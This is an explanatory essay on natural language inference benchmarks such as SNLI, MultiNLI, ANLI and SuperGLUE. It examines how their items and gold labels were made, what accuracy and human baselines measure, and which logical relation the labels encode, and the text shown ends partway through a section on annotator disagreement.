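# What scores on natural language inference benchmarks show about reasoning

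## The task, the benchmarks and what a score reports

Natural language inference (NLI), also called recognising textual entailment, is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Linguists and computer scientists have collected NLI test problems since the mid-1990s, reasoning that a system that handles them well must have some understanding of what sentences mean. Storks, Gao and Chai (2019), in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, found that some of the best systems scored near or above humans, but that researchers still disagreed about how much those scores reflected an ability to draw inferences.

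Some people have concluded from such scores that a system that scores as high as people reasons as they do, and others that a system that fails cannot reason. Both conclusions are easy to find in current work, usually in softer wording. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, describe NLI as a test of reasoning rather than pattern matching, and so as a key indicator of true language understanding. That description makes it easy to treat a high score as proof of reasoning. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) argues from low scores instead. Its evidence includes BERT, a Google language model from 2018 whose accuracy fell on items unlike its training data, and Llama-2, a Meta model from 2023 that did poorly on sentence pairs from computer science journals. It concludes that language models remain a significant distance from human performance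 on inference across domains.

An obvious objection to a 2026 verdict that relies on Llama-2 is that the model is old. A more basic difficulty is that both conclusions require an account of what the score measures, which depends on who wrote the items, how the correct answers were decided and how the system was prepared.

### The three labels

An NLI item has a premise, which is a text to take as given, and a hypothesis, which is a sentence to judge against it. The standard labels are entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction (the premise rules the hypothesis out) and neutral (neither holds). Researchers disagree about how strictly to define "follows", and the definition varies between benchmarks.

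FraCaS, a problem set from 1996, includes an easy item with the premises "A Swede won a Nobel prize" and "Every Swede is a Scandinavian", and the hypothesis "A Scandinavian won a Nobel prize". The correct label is entailment. A harder item swaps the first premise and the hypothesis, so the premises are "A Scandinavian won a Nobel prize" and "Every Swede is a Scandinavian", and the hypothesis is "A Swede won a Nobel prize". The right answer is "Don't know", which corresponds to neutral, because the winner might be a Norwegian or a Dane.

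The two items contain exactly the same three sentences, so a system that considers only which words occur cannot tell them apart. World knowledge is also misleading here. Swedes have won Nobel prizes, so someone who answers from memory will say yes, but the question is only what the premises support.

### How researchers built the benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of items with answers and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The five that matter most here take their sentences from quite different sources.

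Specialists in the study of meaning wrote FraCaS by hand. MacCartney, who later put the problems into machine-readable form, counts 346 of them under nine headings in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*. Quantifiers (words such as "every", "most" and "few") take up 80 problems and matters of time another 75. Each problem targets a particular construction, which makes FraCaS close to a diagnostic test, a set of items built to isolate one ability or to expose one known way of getting answers without it. But the set is small. The heading for verbs has only eight problems, so a couple of lucky guesses there would noticeably change the score. About 52% of the answers are "Yes" and only 9% are "No", so a system that always said yes would be right about half the time.

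The Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, a series of eight competitions that began in 2005, started from existing text instead. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) recounts that the organisers drew sentence pairs from data for other language tasks, including question answering, machine translation and information retrieval. They wanted to know whether a system could make the inferences that practical applications need. In one pair, the premise describes Boris Becker as a former professional tennis player for Germany, and the hypothesis calls him a Wimbledon champion. The hypothesis is true, but the premise does not establish it, so the label is "not entailed". Even so, annotators for the first challenge were instructed to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain.

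Neither collection was large enough to train a modern neural network. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) therefore paid about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write sentences. The workers saw photo captions without the photos. For each caption, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" for entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" for neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" for contradiction. The resulting Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 pairs, with premises averaging 14 words and hypotheses about eight.

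Captions describe concrete scenes and seldom involve belief, time, or what might or should happen, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, kept the writing procedure but changed the source of the premises. Their Multi-Genre corpus (MultiNLI) has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. Five of the genres appear only in the development and test sets, so researchers can report a "matched" score on genres in the training data and a "mismatched" score on genres absent from it.

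In both corpora the worker knew the label before writing the sentence. This is an efficient way to get equal numbers of each label, but it also causes much of the later trouble, because people who must write many definitely false sentences fall into habits. An annotation artifact is a pattern, left by the way people wrote the items, that gives away the label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, cite negation as a familiar example. A "not" or "never" in the hypothesis suggests contradiction even without the premise. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on a test without requiring the ability the test is meant to measure. Choosing contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains a negation is a shortcut that exploits an artifact.

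Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, tried to make such rules useless. A worker received a passage and a target label and had to write a hypothesis that a model would mislabel. The worker saw the model's answer at once and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. When the model was wrong, two other people checked the intended label, and a third settled any disagreement. Only confirmed model errors went into the test sets, which hold 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 items for the three rounds. The first round used BERT. The second and third used groups of models based on RoBERTa, a more heavily trained successor to BERT, which had also been trained on items from the earlier rounds.

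A score on Adversarial NLI (ANLI) therefore depends partly on which models the workers were trying to beat. The BERT model from the first round scores exactly 0% on that round's test set, because the set consists of items it got wrong. Across everything the workers wrote in that round, however, the model's label matched the writer's about 70% of the time. The model and the writers are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from which items the researchers kept.

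### What accuracy counts

Nearly all headline results are accuracies, meaning the share of items on which the system's label matches the recorded answer. When the three labels are equally common, random guessing gets about 33%.

In SNLI and MultiNLI, the recorded answer, or gold label, is decided by majority vote. Each pair in the test and development sets has five labels, one from its writer and four from other workers, and any label chosen by at least three people becomes the gold label. Researchers leave the roughly 2% of pairs with no majority out of the scoring. About 58% of the checked pairs in both corpora are unanimous, but accuracy gives the same weight to scored pairs on which people disagreed. For example, one SNLI premise describes a smiling costumed woman holding an umbrella, and the hypothesis describes a happy woman in a fairy costume holding one. Three people chose neutral,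 one entailment and one contradiction. A system that answers "entailment" is marked wrong, just as it would be if all five had chosen neutral.

A model's score can depend considerably on how many people vote on the correct label. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) used a harder-than-average subset of MultiNLI items for which other researchers had collected 100 human labels each. The majority label differed from the official gold label on 32% of the items. Scoring against the larger vote raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, from 57.7% to 67.5%, with no change in its answers. Other models' scores changed less, and one of the six models scored lower.

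Accuracy also combines items that may require different abilities. In a corpus of ordinary text, rare constructions have little effect on the score because they appear in few items. If one item in twenty depends on the direction of an inference, as the Swede and Scandinavian pair does, a system could get all of those items wrong and still score 95%.

### Fine-tuned and prompted systems

Researchers apply a language model to the task in one of two ways. In fine-tuning, they continue the model's training on the benchmark's training set (392,702 labelled pairs for MultiNLI), adjusting its parameters until its outputs fit the labels. The test items come from the same pool of workers, who followed the same instructions. A fine-tuned model can therefore learn where these workers draw the line between neutral and contradiction, as well as their habits.

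In prompting, the model's parameters stay fixed. The model receives a written instruction, sometimes with a few solved examples, and then the item. In their instruction for MultiNLI, Dikaios and colleagues ask whether the premise entails the hypothesis, list the permitted labels, and require a one-word answer in lowercase. They don't explain what "neutral" covers, so the model has to rely on its general training or infer the meaning from any examples.

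Small changes in the prompt can matter as much as a change of model. Madaan and colleagues found that Llama and Mistral models did fairly badly on most NLI benchmarks with no examples in the prompt, and far better with even one. Dikaios and colleagues found that Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, gave only a single label on MultiNLI when the prompt held one example, but scored 80.7% with fifteen. These models were modest in size or not trained to follow instructions, and stronger ones may well be less sensitive to the prompt.

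A fine-tuned score measures how well a system has learned one benchmark's labelling from many labelled examples, while a prompted score measures how well a system's general training carries over to that labelling under one particular prompt wording. People often compare the two as if they were on the same scale, which is risky.

### Scores from 2015 to 2026

In 2015 a fairly simple classifier based on words and word pairs scored 78.2% on SNLI. Two years later ESIM, a neural network designed for NLI, scored 86.7% on SNLI but only 72.2% on the new MultiNLI. Fine-tuned language models then quickly closed this gap. According to figures collected by Dikaios and colleagues, BERT reached 86.7% on MultiNLI in 2018, and RoBERTa and Google's T5 reached 90.2% and 92.2% in 2019. Most talk of human-level NLI is based on these results.

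Models have taken longer to reach high scores on ANLI. The best RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues trained scored 73.8% on the first round and 44.4% on the third. In 2024, the largest model that Madaan and colleagues prompted, Llama 3.1 405B, still scored below 70% on the third round.

The widest set of figures for late 2026 comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who tested prompted models from several developers alongside fine-tuned RoBERTa. The table below shows some of their accuracy scores in per cent, with ANLI averaged over its three rounds.

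| System | Method | MultiNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | fine-tuned | 87.8 | 70.8 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | prompted | 88.9 | 91.3 | 75.2 |
| OLMo 3 32B | prompted | 89.3 | 90.6 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4o | prompted | 81.5 | 80.1 | 71.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | prompted | 80.7 | 85.6 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | prompted | 74.2 | 88.5 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | prompted, with reasoning before the answer | 71.8 | 88.8 | 77.9 |

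In the RoBERTa row, the MultiNLI and RTE results come from a small model, and the ANLI results come from a larger one trained on ANLI and other datasets. Grok 4.7's results cover only the first 400 items of each task, so its MultiNLI score has a margin of error of about four points either way.

Even allowing for that margin, Grok 4.7's scores are odd. On MultiNLI, this 2026 reasoning model scores about the same as ESIM did in 2017 and well below a small fine-tuned RoBERTa, but on ANLI it scores higher than every other model in the table. It would be a mistake to infer from the MultiNLI scores that Grok and ESIM reason about equally well. Accuracy alone can't show whether Grok draws worse inferences from short everyday sentences than from the longer passages in ANLI, or interprets the labels differently from the workers who voted on them.

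Somewhat older open models do less well on ANLI's third round. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six of them in *The ROI of Small Examples*. They report macro-F1, which scores each label on both missed items and false alarms, then averages those scores. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored 60.0 with no examples and 66.8 with 24.

The leading developers have stopped reporting these benchmarks. Madaan and colleagues found that GPT-3, in 2020, was the only major large language model whose release paper gave an NLI score. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) list 52 benchmarks from the official announcements of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google up to August 2025, and none of the NLI sets is among them. They observe that developers tend to drop a benchmark once scores on it are high. That would explain the absence of MultiNLI, but it fits ANLI poorly, since developers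 were already leaving ANLI out when the best prompted models scored below 70%. It seems more likely that developers' interest shifted towards coding, mathematics and tool use, where the commercial applications are.

The academic studies by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, Perez and colleagues, and Dikaios and colleagues report no scores for any Claude or Gemini model, or for any OpenAI model later than GPT-4o. Anyone who uses NLI scores to argue that the strongest systems of late 2026 can or cannot reason is extrapolating from weaker systems.

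## Which relation between sentences the labels stand for

A score can support a claim only about the relation that the labels encode, and researchers disagree about what that relation is. In *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2022) discuss the premise "The woman is cutting a tomato" and the hypothesis "The woman is slicing a tomato". Most people would probably accept the hypothesis, so common sense suggests entailment. A logician would choose neutral, because the woman might be cutting the tomato into squares. A system that answers "neutral" to such items scores lower if the labels follow common sense than if they follow logic, though its reasoning is the same.

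### Deductive and defeasible inference

An inference is deductively valid if the premise cannot be true while the conclusion is false. It is defeasible if the premise gives good reason to accept the conclusion but further information could overturn it. Gubelmann, Niklaus and Handschuh (2022), in *A Philosophically-Informed Contribution to the Generalization Problem of Neural Natural Language Inference*, add that deductive inferences can be valid because of their form or because of their content. The inference from "all Germans are childcare workers" and "all childcare workers are fingerprint collectors" to "all Germans are fingerprint collectors" is valid by form, because any three groups could replace these. The inference from "Peter's marital status is that of a bachelor" to "Peter is unmarried" is valid by content, because it depends on what "bachelor" means.

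Their example of a defeasible inference is concluding "It has rained" from "The streets are wet". The conclusion is reasonable until one learns that a street-cleaning crew has just passed. The correct label for this pair is neutral on a deductive benchmark but would be entailment on a benchmark of defeasible inference.

It is hard to tell whether MultiNLI's labels stand for deductive or defeasible inference. Its instructions asked workers for a sentence that is "definitely correct" about the situation in the premise, which suggests deduction, but Gubelmann and colleagues conclude from items in the dataset that it is really about defeasible inference. One premise is a fragment of conversation, a question about "matching programs". A question is neither true nor false, so nothing can follow from it deductively. In another item, intended as a contradiction, the premise is a speaker's protest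 that he has said all along that he has no proofs, and the hypothesis is "I've always had the proof that he did it". Both sentences could be true, because the speaker could have been lying.

The lying example is weaker than the question, because people who judge what follows from a text normally assume that the speaker is sincere, and on that assumption the pair is a contradiction. Williams and colleagues defined an entailed hypothesis as one that is "necessarily true or appropriate" whenever the premise is true, and they may have included "appropriate" to allow for premises like the question. Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) report in *Reverse-engineering NLI* that Gubelmann and colleagues (2024) described SNLI and MultiNLI as aiming at deductive validity. Perhaps the workers supplied a looser relation than the designers intended.

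*Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) separates explicit entailments, which follow from word meanings and grammar, from implied ones, which need a further step such as logical reasoning, world knowledge or a grasp of what speakers usually mean. It puts the implied share at 9.33% for SNLI, 3.68% for MultiNLI and 15.66% for ANLI. On these figures, few of MultiNLI's entailments resemble the wet streets example, which counts against calling the corpus defeasible. But the figures also suggest that most of its entailments require little beyond understanding the two sentences, which weakens the score as evidence of reasoning.

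### Three logical readings of the labels

Blanck and colleagues compare three formal definitions of the labels, writing *a* for the premise and *b* for the hypothesis. In the table below, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The arrow is the "if ... then" of elementary logic, so *a* → *b* is false only when *a* is true and *b* is false. □ means "in every possible situation", and ◇ means "in at least one possible situation".

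| Reading | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | *a* → *b* | *a* → ¬*b* | ¬(*a* → *b*) ∧ ¬(*a* → ¬*b*) |
| Strict conditional | □(*a* → *b*) | □(*a* → ¬*b*) | ◇(*a* ∧ *b*) ∧ ◇(*a* ∧ ¬*b*) |
| Existential import | ◇*a* ∧ □(*a* → *b*) | ◇*a* ∧ □(*a* → ¬*b*) | □¬*a* ∨ (◇(*a* ∧ *b*) ∧ ◇(*a* ∧ ¬*b*)) |

Some earlier NLI papers used the material conditional, but it leaves no room for the neutral label. The proof takes two lines:

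1. *a* → *b* fails only if *a* is true and *b* is false, and *a* → ¬*b* fails only if *a* is true and *b* is true.
2. A neutral pair needs both to fail, so *b* would have to be false and true at once.

The strict conditional avoids this because it depends on many situations. In some situations where two dogs are running through a field, they are puppies chasing a stick, and in others they are not, so the pair is neutral. Blanck and colleagues leave open which situations count, but they suggest counting only those similar enough to the real one, because SNLI's workers could use their knowledge of the world.

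The strict reading still differs from entailment in formal logic. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that a definition by possible situations keeps the meanings of words fixed, while formal logic also varies the interpretation of every non-logical word. So "Peter is unmarried" follows from "Peter is a bachelor" under the strict reading, but in formal logic it follows only with an added premise about what bachelors are.

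Under the strict conditional reading, an impossible premise both entails and contradicts every hypothesis, because no situation makes the premise true. The existential-import reading prevents this by requiring the premise to be possible for either label to apply. An impossible premise is then neutral towards every hypothesis, and every pair gets exactly one label. Blanck and colleagues think this reading suits SNLI, where every premise is the caption of a real photo and so describes something that can happen.

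The readings differ on whether a contradiction remains one when its two sentences are swapped. Under the strict conditional, if *a* contradicts *b* then *b* contradicts *a*, since both claims mean that no situation makes the two sentences true together. Under existential import the swap can fail, because *b* becomes the premise and has to be possible. For example, "A man is asleep" contradicts "A man is drawing a square circle", but after the swap the label under this reading is neutral. Existential import guarantees only that if *a* contradicts *b*, then *b* does not entail *a*.

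### Testing the readings on a trained model

To find out which reading SNLI encodes, Blanck and colleagues tested a RoBERTa variant trained on it, which had a macro-F1 of 90.7 on the SNLI test set. They made new pairs by swapping the sentences of existing pairs or by joining two pairs that shared a sentence. Each reading restricts which labels a new pair can have, given the labels of the original pairs. SNLI hypotheses don't normally reappear as premises, so the researchers used them as premises and had a version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 write new hypotheses for them. They mixed some of these generated pairs into the training data. The main results cover only cases where the RoBERTa model had labelled the original pairs correctly.

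The model did well on two-step chains, where both readings require the same label. When *a* entailed *b* and *b* entailed *c*, it judged that *a* entailed *c* 96.8% of the time. When *a* entailed *b* and *b* contradicted *c*, it found a contradiction between *a* and *c* 98.3% of the time. These figures may overstate its ability, because it tended to repeat the label a hypothesis had in its original pair.

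Of the 3,023 swapped contradictions, the model labelled 79.5% as contradictions, 20.1% as neutral and 0.4% as entailments. The strict reading requires contradiction every time, so the model agreed with it on 79.5% of the pairs. The model agreed with existential import, which rules out only entailment, on 99.6%. From this and similar comparisons, Blanck and colleagues conclude that existential import fits the model better, though they accept that they cannot fully separate the two readings.

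The evidence for that conclusion is weak. A prediction that permits two of the three labels is much easier to satisfy than one that permits a single label. The formulas also show that the strict and existential-import readings differ only when the premise is impossible, and the false captions that SNLI's workers wrote mostly describe ordinary scenes, such as pets sitting on a couch. If such a caption describes a possible scene, both readings require contradiction after a swap, so most of the neutral answers count against both.

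Wording probably explains many of the swapped pairs that the model called neutral. Blanck and colleagues examined 50 of them, and in 25 the swap had put "the man" before "a man", or something similar, compared with eight of 50 pairs that stayed contradictions. The training data also mattered. When its generated part came from Llama 3.3 instead of DeepSeek-R1, the model recognised 87.3% of swapped contradictions, up from 79.5%. The experiment is better evidence that the model is fairly consistent than that SNLI follows a particular logic.

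### One scene or two

The difficulty with "the man" and "a man" arises because the formulas leave out which people and events the sentences are about. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2019), in *What Kind of Natural Language Inference are NLP Systems Learning*, discuss an SNLI item whose premise describes a man selling donuts to a customer at a world exhibition. The hypothesis is "A woman drinks her coffee in a small cafe", and the label is contradiction. As separate statements, both sentences could be true. They contradict each other only if the reader assumes that they describe the same situation and that the man and the woman are meant to be the same person. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis observe that this reading would be unsuitable for a legal text, where "a man" normally means only that there is at least one.

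Bowman and colleagues chose the same-scene assumption because both alternatives looked bad. They consider a pair of sentences, one reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. If the sentences can describe different events, the pair is neutral, and only sweeping general claims can contradict each other. If all sentence pairs must describe the same event, then "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today". Photo captions were a compromise, because a worker who read "A dog is lying in the grass" could take the dog to be the most prominent thing in the photo, and very likely the only dog.

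This convention is sensible, but it can't be inferred from the two sentences alone. A fine-tuned model can learn it from half a million examples. A prompted model given only the donut pair and the names of the labels has good reason to answer "neutral", which the benchmark will count as an error. Blanck and colleagues suspect a further hidden assumption, that a caption describes its scene more or less completely. The label for the donut pair seems to depend on that assumption too, since a large exhibition could have both a donut seller and a café.

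### What people should infer and what they do infer

The argument about the right target began soon after the first RTE challenge. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, wanted the organisers to say which inferences a text licenses. They list three:

- An entailment follows from what the text asserts. If Bill murdered John, then Bill killed John.
- A conventional implicature is something the wording commits the author to, even though it is not the main claim. "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" commits the author to Bush being right.
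- A conversational implicature is something a cooperative author would be taken to suggest. "Some soldiers were killed" suggests that not all were, but the author could add that all of them may be dead without contradicting the first statement.

Zaenen and colleagues would accept all three in a test, along with basic shared knowledge, such as how the calendar works or that Baghdad is in Iraq. Some RTE items met none of these conditions. In one, "Green cards are becoming more difficult to obtain" was counted as establishing that they are now difficult to get, although something can become harder and still be easy. In another, the claim that hippos attack people was counted as following from a statement that they often come into conflict with people. In a third, a kidnapping was counted as having happened because a statement said to be from al Qaida claimed it.

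The items also treated background knowledge inconsistently, so a careful reader can do worse on some of them than a careless one. One item required the reader to know that BSE stands for bovine spongiform encephalopathy. Another was marked false even though it required knowing only that "Teen Spirit" is short for the Nirvana song "Smells Like Teen Spirit".

However, the organisers' working definition was that a premise entails a hypothesis if people who read the premise would typically conclude that the hypothesis is "most likely true", given common background knowledge. This does not require the hypothesis to follow logically. Manning (2006), in *Robust Textual Inference*, likewise described the task as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", using whatever common sense is needed. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, recount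 that Manning opposed rules about which inferences are allowed and wanted a task that untrained annotators would find natural.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski agree with him. The logical definition assumes that the meanings of words and constructions can be fixed in advance for every context, which makes it very hard to apply to ordinary text. They think language researchers should try to reproduce the inferences people draw in daily life, even if the process behind those inferences is untidy. The field never formally settled the question, but SNLI and MultiNLI both rely more on natural judgments than on detailed rules.

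*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* calls this approach "entailment by democracy" and accepts it as a way to study how people use language. Matching such labels is a reasonable target for a system that has to understand users, but a high score then shows that the system is good at predicting what most people would conclude, including on items like the hippos, where they conclude more than the premise supports. The approach also assumes that people mostly agree.

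### Attempts at a definition

Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, look for a definition based neither on logic alone nor on a poll of people's opinions. They consider a series of candidates and find a counterexample to each. The table lists the main candidates.

| The premise entails the hypothesis if ... | Premise | Hypothesis | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
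| the material conditional holds | Albany is the capital of New York | Austin is the capital of Texas | Any two true sentences qualify |
| the premise can't be true while the hypothesis is false | Oswego is the capital of New York | El Paso is or is not the capital of Texas | A hypothesis that can't be false follows from anything |
| a deduction leads from one to the other and uses the whole premise | Some mathematical axioms | A theorem with a very difficult proof | No ordinary reader could make the inference |
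| nobody could believe the premise without believing the hypothesis | There are Algerians in Paris | There are Algerians in France | Someone might think Paris is in Italy, so a good inference fails |
| a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is probably true | Lions are dangerous | I am reading something right now | The reader infers this from the act of reading, not from the premise |
| a typical reader would be justified in inferring that the hypothesis is probably true | John entered a million-ticket raffle | John lost the raffle | Losing is very likely, but the premise leaves the winner open |

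Korman and colleagues propose that a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be justified in inferring the hypothesis itself, not merely that it is probable. Because the inference must be justified, a majority of annotators can be wrong. Because the reader is typical, a hypothesis that takes exceptional mathematical skill to derive doesn't count as entailed. Korman and colleagues let the relevant readers vary, since chemists can draw conclusions from a chemical formula that other people can't. The definition's weakness is that it leaves much of the original dispute unresolved, because people can still disagree about which inferences are justified. For example, it doesn't settle whether someone who sees wet streets may infer that it has rained, or only that it probably has.

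The relation they define also lacks two properties of logical consequence. First, extra text can cancel an entailment. A story that ends "And the tree was happy" entails that the tree was happy, but no longer does if "But not really" is added. Second, entailments do not always chain together, because every step of a long proof can be obvious while the conclusion is not obvious from the axioms. A model that accepts each step of a long chain but not the conclusion is therefore inconsistent under the strict conditional, but may be making no mistake under this definition. The two-step chains that Blanck and colleagues used are probably too short for this to make much difference.

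### How much of human reasoning the benchmarks cover

Even with an agreed relation, a benchmark might test only a small part of what people do when they reason. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis argue that people have many ways to reason and choose among them to suit the occasion. A lawyer who reads "Three representatives are needed" would probably accept four, while in casual conversation "three" usually means exactly three. They classify reasoning by whether it concerns a particular situation, is precise or loose, belongs to one genre, needs outside knowledge, and takes place in dialogue.

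By this classification, SNLI covers loose reasoning about particular scenes. General statements don't fit naturally in it, since a photo is unlikely to have a caption like "all men are human". FraCaS covers precise, general reasoning, but only in carefully controlled sentences.

The RTE items depend on outside knowledge that the dataset does not record. In an earlier study, Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis asked linguists and logicians to re-examine 130 RTE items whose official answer was "yes", and about half received a conditional yes or some form of no. In one item, the premise describes Philip Morris as the group that makes Marlboro, and the hypothesis is that it owns the brand. Three experts accepted the hypothesis on the condition that making a product implies owning the brand. The fourth rejected it because making a product does not imply that.

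None of the datasets they reviewed tested how conclusions change during a conversation. In their example, one speaker thinks that Mont Blanc is higher than Mount Ararat, the other says that Ararat is higher, and the first eventually replies "Ok, then". The conclusion that both believe Ararat is higher follows only after that reply.

Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis say that systems trained on these benchmarks learn "a tiny fraction" of human reasoning. This is a judgment rather than a measurement, and their categories are somewhat unstable, because they describe the reasoning in MultiNLI as tied to situations in one passage and as not tied to them in another. They also rely on accuracy drops between datasets, which can have several causes. But their argument that the benchmarks cover only some kinds of reasoning doesn't depend on those drops, and it applies to a prompted model in 2026 as much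 as to BERT. For example, a model's MultiNLI score is not direct evidence of how well it interprets contracts.

A defender of the benchmarks could reply that a narrow test is still informative if those who do well at one kind of reasoning tend to do well at others, as people often assume when they use exams to select students. Researchers would have to compare scores across many kinds of test to show that this holds for language models.

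## What "human level" can mean

"Human level" on an NLI benchmark can refer to any of three claims about a system. The score claim is that the system's score equals a human baseline, the score people obtained on the same items under stated conditions. The ability claim is that the system has the ability people use on the task, so it should also handle other items that people find manageable. The process claim is that the system reaches its answers as people do and makes the same mistakes.

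Each claim can be true without the next being true. Suppose people score 90% on a test of items like the Swede and Scandinavian pair. A program that answers "entailment" whenever the premises contain every word of the hypothesis could also score 90% if that rule fails on few of the test's items. The score claim would then be true of this program, but the ability claim would be false because the program could not tell the two items of that pair apart.

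Some programs translate the sentences into formal logic and search for a proof. *A French Version of the FraCaS Test Suite* (Amblard, Beysson and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers have run several logic-based systems on FraCaS, including one that uses Coq, a tool for checking mathematical proofs. Such a program could get both versions of the item right for any nationality or prize, so the ability claim would hold for the sentences it can translate. The process claim would still be false, because the program would fail on an easy inference if it could not analyse the grammar, while people would understand the sentence but might go wrong for other reasons, such as already believing the conclusion.

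A system can also have the ability without reaching the score, because its competence (what it can do under suitable conditions) may exceed its performance on a given test.

### The SuperGLUE announcements

In January 2021 Microsoft announced that DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, had scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE, a suite of language tasks that includes NLI (*Microsoft DeBERTa surpasses human performance on the SuperGLUE benchmark*). People scored 89.8. An ensemble, combining the answers of several models, scored 90.3. Endicott reports in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test* that a Google system had reached 90.2 a day earlier.

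These figures are averages over eight tasks. Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, list the scores behind them.

| Task | What it tests | People | DeBERTa ensemble | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | yes/no questions about a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 | +1.4 |
| CommitmentBank | NLI | 97.35 | 96.65 | −0.7 |
| COPA | causes and effects | 100.0 | 98.4 | −1.6 |
| MultiRC | questions about several sentences | 66.85 | 75.95 | +9.1 |
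| ReCoRD | filling gaps in news text | 91.5 | 94.3 | +2.8 |
| RTE | NLI | 93.6 | 93.2 | −0.4 |
| WiC | word senses | 80.0 | 77.5 | −2.5 |
| WSC | what a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
| Average | | 89.8 | 90.3 | +0.5 |

DeBERTa trailed people on five of the eight tasks, including both NLI tasks. Its higher average came mainly from MultiRC. Without that task, people would have led by 93.1 to 92.3. The AI Index (2021), an annual report on the state of AI, made the general point that a higher average does not mean that systems have surpassed people on every task.

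SuperGLUE also has a diagnostic NLI set that does not count towards the average. Its score is the correlation between a system's answers and the correct labels, multiplied by 100, so random guessing gets about 0. People scored 76.6 and DeBERTa 66.7. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a leaderboard from two years later. On it, a system called VEGA v2 scored 96.0 on RTE, comfortably above people, but the best diagnostic score among the top five systems was 72.9, still below the human score. VEGA v2 scored −0.4 on the diagnostic set. A faulty submission seems a likelier cause than a complete inability to do NLI, but in either case the score did not lower VEGA v2's average.

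Microsoft's announcement called the result a milestone towards general AI but said the model was "by no means reaching the human-level intelligence" of language understanding. *DeBERTa* (2020), the research paper on the model, contains the same disclaimer. Microsoft's reason was that people can use what they learned from earlier tasks to solve a new one with little or no demonstration.

That reason doesn't apply to the prompted models in the table of late-2026 scores, which get between 80% and 91% on RTE with no fine-tuning. Microsoft was right that its score didn't establish the ability claim, but denying that claim for current systems requires a different argument.

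### How researchers obtain human baselines

The human score of 93.6% on RTE came from paid online workers. According to Declerck and colleagues, the workers read guidelines and labelled 20 practice items, and those who got at least 65% right went on to the real test. Five of them labelled each of 500 items, out of 3,000 in the test set, and the majority label counted as the human answer. The samples for CommitmentBank, the diagnostic set and four other SuperGLUE sets had only 100 items each.

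A system answers the whole test, but people answer only a sample of it, so the two scores are based on different sets of items. With 500 items, the human score on RTE has a margin of error of about two points either way, so DeBERTa's deficit of 0.4 points is too small to show that it does worse than people. With 100 items, a single answer changes the human score by one point.

Pay and motivation also varied. Workers earned an average of $23.75 an hour on the six sets with 100-item samples, $17 on RTE and $3.60 on ReCoRD. For MultiRC, the task that decided the 2021 average, four people answered 166 items at an unknown rate of pay. They got about 18% of these simple true-or-false judgments wrong, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that pay was part of the reason. This is hard to prove, but carelessness among those four people would be enough to explain the widely reported 2021 result.

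Answer keys also contain errors. In one MultiRC item about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. In a BoolQ item, the passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable shampoo, yet the key gives "true" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. A careful reader loses points on such items, while a fine-tuned system may not if it has learned the quirks of the labels.

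The human baseline can also be distorted against the machine, because a majority vote of five people is usually more accurate than one person. If each person were right 80% of the time on a two-way choice and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time, very close to the RTE baseline. Real errors are not independent, so the gain is smaller, but a system that equals such a baseline has probably beaten the average worker. The workers were not experts, though, so beating them is a weaker result than beating humans at chess, which people take to mean beating Garry Kasparov.

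Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence that the systems of 2023 were superhuman. Critics of benchmarks often leave out the paper's other conclusion, that for the same reasons there is no evidence that people are still better.

### When people disagree about the answer

Some disagreement would remain even with better pay and a clean answer key. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI and RTE, and asked 50 people to rate each pair on a slider for how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise. After the researchers dropped unreliable raters and a few unusable pairs, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

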